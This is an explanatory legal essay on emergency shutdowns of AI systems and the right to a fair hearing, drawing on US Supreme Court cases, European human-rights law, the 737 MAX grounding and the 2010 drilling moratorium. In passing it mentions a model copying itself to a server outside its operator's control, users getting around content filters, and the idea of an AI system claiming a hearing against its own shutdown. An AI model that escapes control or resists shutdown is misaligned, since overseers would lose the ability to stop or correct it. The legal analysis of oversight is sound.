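# Emergency shutdown of dangerous AI systems and the right to a fair hearing

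## What a fair hearing requires and what an emergency shutdown does

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is an official order that the system stop running, or that its provider stop offering it, and the order takes effect before anyone has settled the dispute about it. The law normally requires a fair hearing before such a decision. In a fair hearing, the authority tells the people affected what the case against them is, they get a real chance to answer it, and an impartial decision-maker rules and gives reasons. The argument for an emergency order is that there is no time to do this first. Food inspectors and aviation regulators have faced this conflict for generations, but the rules for AI are mostly missing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only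 seven. None of them fully settles when a stopped system may run again.

Suppose that at noon an agency receives a test report on a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers and which customers reach over the internet. According to the report, the model gives working instructions for a pathogen that could kill a great many people, and at least one user seems to be following them. The provider sees the report at one o'clock, and its engineers think that the testers misread the output and that the steps would fail in a laboratory. By evening the agency's own scientists still can't tell who is right. If the provider is right, ordering the model off would make it lose revenue, and perhaps customers, for nothing. But waiting for a hearing next month would lead to deaths that no ruling could undo if the provider is wrong.

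The agency can hold a prior hearing, before its order takes effect, or a later hearing, afterward (lawyers call this a post-deprivation hearing). Much of the relevant law concerns when a later hearing is enough.

### The elements of a fair hearing

In the United States the starting point is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The fullest list of what that can mean comes from a dispute about welfare payments, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), and a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets it out. Before cutting off welfare, the state had to provide:

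- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to confront hostile witnesses and to present evidence and argument orally;
- a lawyer, if the recipient wanted to retain one;
- an impartial decision-maker;
- a decision resting only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing;
- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

This is close to a trial, and by 1976 *Goldberg* was the only case in which the Court had required so much before a temporary loss. A fair hearing always requires at least notice of the case and an opportunity to answer it, "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner".

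Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the member states of the Council of Europe, applies when a court decides a criminal charge or a dispute over "civil rights and obligations". In these cases, everyone is entitled to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal. A company's claim that it may keep selling its service would probably count as a civil dispute, and states have more latitude in civil disputes than in criminal cases.

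"Fair trial" in the strict sense is a standard for courts. An agency or a minister would usually order an AI shutdown, and fewer rights apply to their decisions. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the court's registry and not binding on the judges, summarizes the requirements. An agency may decide without meeting Article 6 in every respect if a judicial body with "full jurisdiction" can review the decision afterwards. Full jurisdiction means power over all the questions of fact and law that matter to the dispute. The court has applied this requirement flexibly in technical fields, where reviewing judges need not substitute their own opinion for the agency's. A lighter review is also easier to justify if the agency gave the complainant a decent procedure first.

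In an emergency shutdown, these two considerations conflict. The subject is highly technical, which favours a light review, but the agency will have skipped most of the procedure, which favours a searching one. In any case, judges can defer only so far. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), the European court found a breach because France's highest administrative court had treated a minister's opinion on the decisive question as binding. A reviewing court that simply accepted the agency's claim that the model was dangerous would raise the same problem.

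Calling the shutdown temporary doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 6 either. Since *Micallef v. Malta* (2009), the article has covered an interim measure that effectively determines the civil right at stake, however briefly the measure lasts. Whether a two-week suspension does that seems arguable. A six-month suspension of a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) looks much more like a final decision, because a competitor may overtake the model within months.

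European Union law is stricter about timing. The European Union's *Article 41 Right to good administration* (2016), part of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, gives every person the right to be heard *before* an individual measure that would adversely affect them is taken. It also gives them access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets, and a statement of reasons. It applies to the Union's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. *Article 47*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, covers the court stage and guarantees an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal, with the possibility of advice, defence and representation. Article 41 has no express exception for emergencies, so read literally, it would require the noon agency, if it were a Union body, to give the provider a hearing that same day.

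### The Mathews test

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes, and when, by a weighing exercise that comes from the *Mathews* case itself. Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency looked at his questionnaire and his medical reports, wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, considered his written reply, and stopped the payments. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing of the *Goldberg* kind first. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

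- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes that interest away by mistake, and how much more procedure would reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

There are options between a full trial and no process at all. The Court noted that it had earlier approved a scheme for dismissing federal employees that gave them notice, a copy of the charge, time for a written answer and a chance to appear in person before dismissal, and an evidentiary hearing only afterwards. It had also required a hearing before a driver's licence was taken away, but only on whether there was probable cause to think the driver at fault.

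The same test applies to the agency's decision at noon. The provider has a lot of money at stake but, unlike a welfare recipient, does not need it to live on while it waits. The risk of error is high. In Eldridge's case, the Court trusted the written evidence because it came from doctors who had examined the patient and used standard methods. A few hours-old test results on a new model, which the provider disputes, are much less reliable. More procedure would therefore help, but the useful procedure is probably brief. A call in which the provider's engineers see the transcripts and rerun the test could expose a misreading by three o'clock. Waiting a month for cross-examination might reveal more, but would do far more harm if the report is true.

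The government's interest has to be measured over the same intervals. Preventing mass deaths outweighs almost anything, but the agency has to justify its refusal to wait, and refusing to wait an hour needs a different justification from refusing to wait a day. If the report suggests that an attack is under way tonight, the afternoon call may be all the provider gets before the order. On these facts, the test seems to favour a short exchange before the order, without an evidentiary hearing, and a full hearing within days afterwards. Another judge could weigh it differently, particularly if the agency had held the report for a week without acting.

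*Mathews* is hard to apply to emergency shutdowns of AI systems because there is no body of decisions comparable to the one the Court had for disability benefits, so any judge who puts a figure on the second factor is guessing. The Court wanted rules that suit the general run of cases, and the disability programme was paying about 3.7 million people. Even there, the parties disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes, offering reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted.

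The test also determines only what procedure the government owes, so an agency needs separate legal authority to issue the order. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could run an approval system for AI models. Perez observes that Congress has not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI. An agency acting today would therefore have to rely on a statute written for another purpose.

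### Who has something to lose

The provider has the clearest claim to a hearing, because an order would be addressed to it and it owns the model and the contracts. Under American law, a court must still decide whether what the provider loses is "liberty" or "property" in the constitutional sense, a point the government had conceded about disability benefits in *Mathews*. Mark and Scher regard due process objections to an approval scheme as negligible, but they advise regulators to define what entitlement a laboratory has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. Their assessment of those objections covers models that still await permission. A company with a product on the market and paying customers has more to lose, and an order to withdraw the product is easier to describe as taking something away.

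A customer that has built its own service on the model, such as a hospital or a software firm, may suffer more from a sudden stop than the provider does, and it had no part in the alleged fault. A stop can also affect third parties, such as the hospital's patients, who may not know that the model exists. Both groups are in a weak legal position because Article 6 applies only where the outcome of the proceedings is directly decisive for a person's right, and "tenuous connections or remote consequences" are not enough. A customer with a contract might meet this test, but a patient probably would not.

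Their losses can be physical, though. Perez compares an AI shutdown to the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. But an unwarranted stop can injure the riders. In practice the agency must consider the patients, and the best argument for hearing from the provider and its large customers before the order is that they know what else the shutdown will stop.

The AI system itself has no standing under current law, but some writers ask whether future systems should be able to claim their own hearing.

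### Degrees of stopping

"Shutdown" covers measures that differ a great deal in what they destroy. Mark and Scher treat training, the release of a model's weights and access through an API (the interface by which customers' software sends requests to the model) as separate points of control. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model has acquired in training, and whoever holds them can run it. From mildest to most drastic, an order might require the provider to:

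- Disable one capability. A classifier, which is a filter that screens requests, blocks those about pathogens or sends them to a weaker model. Most customers would hardly notice, but users sometimes find ways around such filters.
- Limit access, for instance to customers whom the provider has vetted. This works only if the provider can tell its users apart. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, could not sort its users by nationality and so answered an order against foreign access by withdrawing two models from everyone.
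- Suspend the service and keep the weights. The servers stop answering, and the provider can start them again when the agency allows it.
- Halt training. Engineers save the current state of the model and can resume from it later. This does nothing about a model that is already in service, so it would not help at noon; it matters when the danger comes from the model still in training.
- Delete the weights. If every copy goes, the provider can only train a new model, at great cost, and the result will not be the same one.

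The choice among these affects how much procedure the agency owes, because the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a claim to a prior hearing rests on the idea that a later hearing cannot give full relief. Eldridge would recover all his back payments if he won, and that weighed heavily against his claim. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought this reasoning unrealistic because, while Eldridge waited, a lender had foreclosed on the family's home, the furniture had been repossessed, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

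A provider is in a worse position than Eldridge in one respect, since nobody automatically pays it the revenue it lost during a mistaken suspension. European Union law does require the Union to compensate for damage that its institutions cause in performing their duties, under principles common to the member states' laws. A statute that promised compensation for wrongful shutdowns would weaken the case for a prior hearing, at least for the provider's financial losses, but it would do less for a customer whose business had failed in the meantime.

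Duration matters for the same reason. The Court counted the possible length of a wrongful loss as a factor, and accepted a wait of more than a year between the end of the payments and a decision after a hearing. An AI model's suspension can technically be reversed as long as the weights exist, but after a year the customers will have gone elsewhere and the model may be worth little.

The argument for a prior hearing seems strongest when an agency wants to delete a model's weights. Once the service is off, deletion adds protection only against someone stealing the weights or secretly restarting the model, and guards and access controls can usually cover that risk for the weeks a hearing takes. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence in the case. If the provider says that the testers misread the output, checking that claim requires running the model again under supervision. So an agency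 could reasonably suspend the service at once but hear the provider before deleting anything, unless there is a credible threat that someone is about to steal the weights.

### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this assumes that someone can switch the model off. An agency can send the order for a hosted model to its provider, which controls the servers and can comply within hours. But if the developer has published the model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone who downloaded the files can run a copy on their own hardware. An agency could order the developer and the download sites to take the files down, and cloud companies within its jurisdiction to stop running the model for customers, but copies on private machines or abroad would keep running. The agency couldn't notify the holders of those copies either, because nobody has a list of them.

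For open-weight models, the important decision comes before publication. An official who wants to prevent a dangerous release can usually hear the developer first, because officials rarely have to decide within hours about an unpublished model. The legal objections also change. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to treat a limit on open release as an administrative prior restraint, a kind of advance control that they believe judges would probably allow.

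An order to the hosting company may not fully stop a system that acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, credentials and other people's computers. Perez points out that many actors share control over such a system, so a stop at one place may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for agentic systems and physical harms. The percentages deserve some caution because incident collections depend on what people report and the coders were AI systems. Still, the split suggests that better legal powers alone would not have stopped many of the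 agents. Perez therefore proposes that the law require anyone who could interrupt an agentic system to keep a working means of doing so, and that authorities have emergency powers over the infrastructure on which it runs. An agency could then send its order to more places, and more companies would have a claim to be heard about it.

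## When American law lets the state act before the hearing

American officials often act first and hear the other side afterwards. The constitutional case law on when they may do so begins with a dispute over poultry in Chicago. On October 2, 1906, city health officials came to a cold storage warehouse and demanded forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone putrid, so that they could destroy it. The city's ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy such food at once and did not provide for a hearing. The company, which was storing the poultry for a wholesale dealer, refused. It argued that the poultry was wholesome and would stay so for three months in storage, so the city had plenty of time to hear the owner first.

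In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city, holding that it was largely up to the legislature whether the destruction of unfit food had to wait for a hearing. If it always had to wait, somebody would need to guard the food in the meantime, which would cost money and might not work. The owner would still get a hearing by suing the people who had destroyed its property. The inspectors' finding would not bind the jury in that suit, and the people being sued would have to prove that the food had been unfit, or pay for it. The Court took this idea from earlier cases, including one from Massachusetts about a horse that a board of health had ordered killed for glanders, a contagious disease. The Massachusetts judges reasoned that if a statute offers the owner no compensation, it may leave officials to act "at their peril".

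The company's lawyer objected that by destroying the poultry, the city would also destroy the proof that it was good. That objection matters for AI too. The Court did not answer him directly, but its rule on the burden of proof is a partial answer, because the officials had to prove their case and missing evidence would hurt them. The Court also set no deadline for a hearing, so the owner would have to wait until an ordinary damages suit reached a jury.

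The officials had also gone further than the ordinance allowed. When the company refused to hand over the barrels, they shut down the whole warehouse, which held about two million dollars' worth of goods, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out. The U.S. Supreme Court said this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but it did not decide the point, because the company's lawyer had set it aside to get a ruling on the ordinance itself. A provider could still cite the remark, because taking a whole model offline over one dangerous capability looks much like closing a warehouse over forty-seven barrels, at least if the provider could have disabled that capability alone.

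### Seizures without an emergency

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) concerned Nutrilite, a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. The government objected to the salesmen's booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*, and did not claim that the product itself was dangerous. The booklet's 1947 version credited the supplement with curing or greatly helping complaints from ulcers to deafness. Federal law normally allowed the government only one seizure suit at a time over the same alleged mislabelling. It allowed several if the responsible agency found, without a hearing, probable cause to believe that the label would mislead buyers in a way that harmed them. Officials made that finding, and between September and December 1948 the government carried out eleven seizures, each with its own lawsuit. The distributor cut pages from the booklet and then added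 new ones, and officials made a new finding against each version.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the distributor had no right to a hearing before the seizures. The agency's finding only allowed a lawsuit to begin, the Attorney General could decline to bring it, and the owner would get a full hearing once the case was in court. The Court compared this with a grand jury, the panel of citizens that can put a person on trial without hearing from them. It held that if only property is at stake, a hearing "at some stage" is enough. The seizures were allowed even though the capsules were harmless, because Congress was free to conclude that misleading labels do as much damage as bad food. Here too the Court set no time limit. The distributor could have the eleven suits joined into one trial but had to wait for it.

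Justice Jackson dissented because three judges had found, after a long trial, that the government spread its suits around the country to harass the company and intended the publicity to hurt its business before any court could try the issues. There was no emergency, and the agency had known about the product for years. Jackson assumed that the power itself was constitutional but thought the government might have abused it, and he objected that the majority had not addressed this. Justice Frankfurter agreed with the majority on the Constitution but sided with Jackson because he could not answer Jackson's objection. The government's separate suit to stop interstate shipments of Nutrilite ended with an injunction that the company consented to, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Action to enjoin and restrain interstate shipment of Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1951).

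*Ewing* is the broadest of these decisions, and a government defending an AI shutdown would certainly cite it. Read broadly, it would let Congress authorize shutdowns without any emergency. But Jackson's objection would also come up in an AI case. An agency that can act first can harm a company before a court examines the agency's reasons, so it can use that power to punish the company without ever winning a case.

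### Closing a mine on an inspector's word

Surface coal mining can leave unstable slopes and dams of waste above people's homes. In 1977 the U.S. Congress passed a law to regulate it and created an office in the Interior Department to enforce the law. If a federal inspector finds a condition that imminently endangers the public, or that can reasonably be expected to cause significant and imminent environmental harm, the inspector must order the dangerous part of the operation to stop immediately. No judge has to approve the order, and the operator has no right to a hearing first.

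Lower courts disagreed about whether this was constitutional. One ruled that an order to stop mining for thirty days without notice or a hearing denied due process, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. A federal court in Tennessee upheld the inspectors' power in June 1980, according to the Reporter's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* (1980).

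The U.S. Supreme Court decided the Virginia dispute in 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn Inc*. The coal producers were challenging the law as a whole, not a particular closure. The Court upheld the use of closure orders because they respond to situations that call for swift action. The trial judge had objected that the inspectors' criteria were subjective, but the justices thought them specific enough to control the inspectors and reduce the risk of mistakes. The Act's definition of imminent danger, for instance, depends on whether a rational person would stay exposed to the hazard for as long as it takes to fix it. Inspectors would sometimes get this wrong, but the Court regarded some error as unavoidable in any regulatory programme. It also mattered that an operator could get relief quickly, since the Secretary of the Interior must answer within five days when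 a company asks for a closure to be lifted temporarily.

### How soon the later hearing must come

On June 22, 1976, a harness horse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York. Two days later a racing official told its trainer, John Barchi, that a urine test had revealed a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. Under the state's rules, a positive test created a presumption that the trainer had either drugged the horse or guarded it carelessly, and the trainer had to rebut it. On July 8 the official suspended Barchi for fifteen days, starting July 10.

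In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend Barchi, a racehorse trainer whose horse had tested positive for a drug, before a full hearing. The state needed only probable cause, and its testing official's report was enough at this stage, "although untested and not beyond error". Barchi had also had sixteen days and more than one chance to tell investigators his side. But state law set no date for the later hearing, gave the racing board up to thirty days afterward to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout. A trainer suspended for fifteen days would probably serve the whole penalty before the state had to prove anything. The state offered no reason for the delay, and the Court thought a quick decision was as much in the state's interest as in Barchi's. The suspension was unconstitutional because New York law did not ensure that the hearing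 would begin and end "without appreciable delay".

Four of the nine justices, led by Justice Brennan, agreed with that result but declined to decide whether Barchi should have had a hearing first. They stressed that even a short suspension can lose a trainer clients, because an owner whose trainer is barred will move the horse to another trainer at once so that it can race, and often never brings it back. A hearing after the clients have left is of little use, so Brennan thought it must come before the suspension or immediately after it. He also doubted that New York needed to suspend Barchi without a prior hearing, since it had waited sixteen days after the positive test, though the majority did not hold the wait against the state.

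Nine years later a bank president, Mallen, tried to use *Barchi* against the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures Americans' bank deposits. A grand jury had indicted him in December 1986 for making false statements to the FDIC and to his own bank in Kanawha, Iowa. The agency suspended him without a hearing on January 20, 1987. The statute entitled him to a hearing within thirty days of requesting one and gave the agency another sixty days to decide, so he might wait ninety days for a decision. He asked for a hearing to be held by February 9. The agency offered February 18, but he sued before that date, and the trial judge ruled that the procedure was too slow.

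In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the trial judge. It assessed the delay using factors much like those in the *Mathews* test: the harm the delay does to the private interest, the government's reasons for it, and how likely it is that the first decision was wrong. Mallen's livelihood was important, but the public also had an interest in a correct decision about whether his presence would endanger depositors or public confidence, and that question could be complicated. The Court added that haste might hurt the suspended officer, because an agency still in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place. It gave the most weight to the fact that a grand jury, independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause that Mallen had committed a felony, which made it unlikely that the suspension was baseless.

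The Court distinguished Barchi's case because his penalty had a fixed length and could run out before the state proved anything, whereas an acquittal would have ended Mallen's suspension at once. Mallen also had no automatic right to call witnesses. The hearing officer could decide whether written evidence was enough, and Mallen had sued before giving the officer the chance to decide.

The FDIC won, but the case also shows how much can change during a dispute over procedure. By the time the justices ruled, a jury had convicted Mallen, Iowa's banking superintendent had put his bank into receivership, and another bank was using the building as a branch.

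### The conditions for acting first

As the U.S. Supreme Court summarized the law in *Mallen*, an important government interest, together with "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless, can justify a later hearing in limited cases that demand prompt action. Taken together, the five decisions suggest four conditions:

- an important public interest;
- a need for speed;
- a responsible official who applies a defined standard to some evidence;
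- a prompt later hearing.

The importance of the interest will rarely be in doubt. If the integrity of harness racing was enough, preventing mass deaths certainly is.

Judges have also required little proof of urgency. The company said the Chicago poultry would have kept for three months, and Nutrilite itself was not dangerous. In both cases the Court accepted a legislature's judgement that officials should not have to wait for a hearing. These cases are less help to an agency that relies on a statute written for another purpose. Congress will not have made that judgement about AI models, so the agency would probably have to prove the urgency itself.

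The third condition is more demanding, and the decisions are most alike on this point. Inspectors had to find that food was unfit to eat, or that a hazard was one a rational person would not tolerate. Often, someone besides the official who gave the order had also looked at the matter. A laboratory had tested the horse, a grand jury had indicted the banker, and the Attorney General had to agree to sue over the vitamins. Each of these checks made it harder for one official to stop a business on a hunch, though none involved hearing the owner's side.

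The Court has become stricter about the timing of the later hearing. It set no deadline in 1908 or 1950. In *Barchi* (1979) it struck down a suspension because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing, and in *Mallen* (1988) it accepted ninety days only after looking closely at the reasons. The 1908 decision is still good authority for acting before a hearing, and *Mallen* cites it for that point. But a new statute that let an agency switch off a model and set no date for a hearing would be hard to reconcile with *Barchi*, particularly if the order was likely to cause its harm within weeks.

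### Who has to sign

Congress can meet these conditions in different ways, and existing statutes differ most in whose signature the order needs.

Under the federal workplace safety law (29 U.S.C. 662), an inspector can't close a dangerous site without a court order. An inspector who finds a danger that could kill or seriously injure workers before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it has to warn the workers and the employer, and tell them that he is recommending court action. The Secretary of Labor has to request the order from a federal district court. In an urgent case, the judge can grant it without hearing the employer, but it then expires after five days at most.

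Two details of this law would be useful in an AI statute. First, a judge's order can let some people stay on site to remove the danger or to shut down a continuous process safely. Perez treats the shutdown of such a process as a separate type of stop, the "sequenced shutdown", and an AI system running part of a hospital or a power network might need one too. Second, if the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to seek an order, workers who may be injured can ask a court to compel the Secretary to seek one, whereas most emergency powers protect only against unnecessary stops.

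Section 303 of the Clean Air Act also normally requires the Environmental Protection Agency to go to court when it receives evidence that a source of pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". But if a lawsuit can't assure protection quickly enough, the head of the agency can issue an order that takes effect immediately. The agency must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate. The order lasts no more than sixty days unless the agency files suit within that time, which extends it by fourteen days, or longer if the court allows. The section doesn't give the polluter an agency hearing during the sixty days. The polluter's main protection is that the agency must take the case to a judge to keep the order in force.

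The surface mining law goes furthest, because the inspector at the mine can sign the closure order. In return, the operator gets quick review. Under section 1271 of title 30 of the U.S. Code, a closure expires after thirty days unless officials hold a public hearing at the site or close enough to visit it. The operator can also ask for a formal hearing and for temporary relief, which the Secretary must grant or deny within five days. If the dispute reaches a court, section 1276 lets the judge suspend the order until the final ruling if the operator shows that it is likely to win and that reopening would not endanger the public.

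A hosted model could technically be shut down on the signature of a judge, the agency or an inspector. Requiring a judge's signature means that someone impartial decides before the provider is shut down. This need not be slow, since federal judges can rule on urgent requests the same day, but a judge with no technical staff would have to rely mostly on the agency's affidavit. If the agency signs, its scientists can weigh the evidence, but the same people then both accuse and decide. An inspector's signature makes sense at a mine because the inspector can see the hazard firsthand. The nearest equivalent would be an evaluator stationed inside an AI company, and the power to shut down a service that hospitals depend on seems a lot to give one such person.

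A combination looks better than any of them alone. The head of an agency could order the stop, and the order would lapse after about five days unless a judge extended it. This would be as fast as the Clean Air Act, but the time before a judge must review the case would fall from two months to less than a week.

### Rotten food and predicted catastrophes

In most of these cases, the official could point to something that already existed. An inspector could smell the meat, and a test could show whether a urine sample contained a drug. Predicting that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, or that its operators will lose control of it, is different. Such a prediction depends on what users will attempt, whether the safeguards hold, and often on abilities that nobody has measured well.

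A legislature could narrow this gap by choosing the trigger carefully. The surface mining law already covers harm that has not happened yet, as long as it can reasonably be expected. An AI statute could list test results that a second tester can reproduce, such as the model giving working instructions for a listed pathogen or copying itself to a server outside its operator's control. An official would then not have to find that a catastrophe is coming. The law could presume danger from the result and let the provider rebut that presumption, much as New York presumed a trainer's fault from a horse's positive test. But New York had a prescribed procedure for testing horses, and trainers had a clear duty to guard them. Methods for testing AI models are less settled, and experts disagree about how well a test result predicts actual harm. A court might accept such a presumption as grounds for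 a shutdown of a few days but not of several months.

The rational-person test from mining law is also less helpful here. Most people can see that they shouldn't live below a failing dam, but they can't tell from a transcript whether a laboratory protocol would work. Perez argues that the law must settle whose knowledge counts, and he proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. Evaluators with that access could also serve the function that the grand jury served in *Mallen*. If evaluators outside the agency had examined the test results and found them alarming, a court would have another reason to trust the order.

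A jury in 1908 could decide whether some poultry had been rotten, but a later hearing on an AI shutdown may have no way to settle whether the order prevented a disaster. If an agency stops a model and no disaster follows, the facts fit both the agency's claim that the order worked and the provider's claim that there was never any danger. Officials who had to prove that a catastrophe would otherwise have happened would lose many cases in which they had been right to act, while a provider that had to prove the opposite would lose almost all of them. It makes more sense for the hearing to decide whether the trigger for the shutdown was met, which engineers can check by running the test again if someone has kept the model's weights.

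Damages were also a more workable remedy for poultry than they would be for an AI shutdown. The inspectors in Chicago could perhaps have paid for forty-seven barrels, but no official could pay for a frontier company's lost revenue, and an official who was personally liable for it would hardly ever sign an order. Federal law has since moved away from holding officials personally liable for ordinary property damage. Such claims are now generally brought against the United States, and the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes those that challenge an official's discretionary decision. Officials therefore no longer have to fear ruin, but a wrongly stopped company may be left without the lawsuit that made the 1908 arrangement fair. Unless Congress provided compensation, the company's main remedy would be a hearing that could lift the order.

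Even a generous award may come too late for a suspended provider. Its customers may be as slow to return as the owners of the horses Barchi trained, and if the provider goes bankrupt before it wins, most of the money goes to its creditors.

The threat of damages also doesn't deter officials from waiting too long. After an attack that killed thousands, the victims' families could sue the provider, though their claims might far exceed what it could pay. After an extinction, no one would be left to bring a claim or pay one. A government weighing a delay therefore can't count on compensation to repair the harm if the danger turns out to be real. This is probably the best argument for letting it act before a hearing, and it is stronger than any argument Chicago could make in the poultry case.

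The provider should still get a prompt hearing once the model is off. Its claim to one under the *Mallen* factors is stronger than the bank president's, because it loses customers during a delay and usually no grand jury or similar body will have vouched for the evidence. Ninety days therefore looks too long, and the mining law's five days for a decision on temporary relief seems more suitable. A full hearing would take longer, since the parties would have to rerun tests and argue about what the results mean. The model could reasonably stay off in the meantime if the agency's evidence held up at the five-day decision. As the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Mallen*, restoring a suspended officer before anyone has weighed the evidence creates the same risk as never suspending him.

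## How the Boeing 737 MAX and Gulf oil drilling were stopped

A mine inspector closes one site, and New York suspended one trainer, but twice in recent decades American agencies stopped a whole class of technology before anyone knew exactly why one or two examples of it had failed. The Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country in 2019. A judge blocked the drilling halt in less than a month, while the grounding lasted until Boeing had changed the aircraft.

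### Grounding the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about thirteen minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. China grounded the model on March 11 and the European regulator on March 12. The FAA followed on March 13 and was the last of the main aviation regulators to act, according to Perez. Until then it had kept saying the aircraft was safe, Axios reported in *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

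The legal basis was section 46105(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which lets the head of the FAA issue orders that take effect immediately if he determines that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. He doesn't need a judge's approval and doesn't have to hear from the manufacturer or the airlines first.

The FAA set out its evidence in the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Investigators had just learned from the wreckage how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured after takeoff, and newly refined satellite data showed its flight path. Together these indicated "some similarities" between the crashes, which warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA did not claim to know the cause, but it did have a candidate. According to Business Jet Traveler, the agency had warned in a directive of November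 7, 2018 that bad data from one sensor could lead the aircraft into a dive and possibly a crash. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down automatically. The FAA had let the fleet keep flying with that warning for four months, and in hindsight it asked for too much evidence before grounding the planes.

Both aircraft that crashed were 737-8s, but the order also covered the 737-9 because the two versions had nearly identical designs. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Airlines could get permits to fly aircraft without passengers to a storage base or for repairs and testing, and experimental certificates were available for work on design changes. While the grounding was in force, Boeing could therefore collect the evidence needed to lift it.

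An airline or Boeing could have asked a federal court of appeals to review the order within sixty days. The court could have suspended the order in the meantime for good cause, but by statute it had to accept the FAA's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them. The FAA had found only that the similarities deserved investigation, which would have been hard to disprove. Boeing had little reason to challenge the order, since it had recommended the grounding on March 13 while expressing "full confidence" in the aircraft. The deadline passed in May 2019, eighteen months before the grounding ended. A company that accepted the grounding in March but thought by December that it had lasted too long would have needed the court's permission to file late.

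Affected companies had a better chance to be heard about the conditions of return. The statute required the FAA to begin a proceeding on the emergency immediately, but it set no date for finishing one. As the agency recounts in the rescission notice, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), it proposed the corrective work on August 6, 2020, almost seventeen months after the grounding, and invited public comment. It approved the amended design on November 17 and lifted the order the next day, subject to these conditions:

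- Airlines had to complete the corrective work on each existing American aircraft before it flew again. This included a software change, as Perez notes.
- Newly built aircraft had to match the amended design.
- Airlines had to give their pilots new training and carry out maintenance.
- Foreign aircraft could enter American airspace if their own regulator required the amended design or something at least as safe.

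Before the 737 MAX could return to service, the FAA asked for proof that the known hazard was gone. It never set a date for the fleet's return or made the return depend on the end of the accident investigations. The agency had handled the Boeing 787 similarly in 2013, after two lithium-ion battery incidents. Airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method.

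### The drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in almost 5,000 feet of water, exploded and killed eleven workers. Oil flowed from the well for almost three months. It was still flowing on May 28, when Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells, and his department stopped considering new permits. Wells already producing oil could continue. The law on offshore leases allowed him to suspend operations that threatened "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm".

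Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued on June 7, and about forty other companies joined the case. The order was not addressed to them, so their position was like that of an AI provider's business customers. The court still let them challenge the order because they were already losing contracts because of it. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing on June 21 and blocked the moratorium the next day.

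The judge relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and did not rule on constitutional due process. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010), he accepted that he couldn't substitute his judgement for the agency's, but found that the department had not explained its decision. Its safety report discussed the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium applied below 500 feet. The report did not analyse the danger from the 33 wells, although most of the rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. There was no sign that the department had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.

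The department had also misdescribed its expert review. The report's summary said that seven engineers had peer-reviewed the recommendations, but five of them said publicly that they disagreed with the blanket moratorium. The draft they saw had proposed a pause only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and the blanket moratorium was added afterwards.

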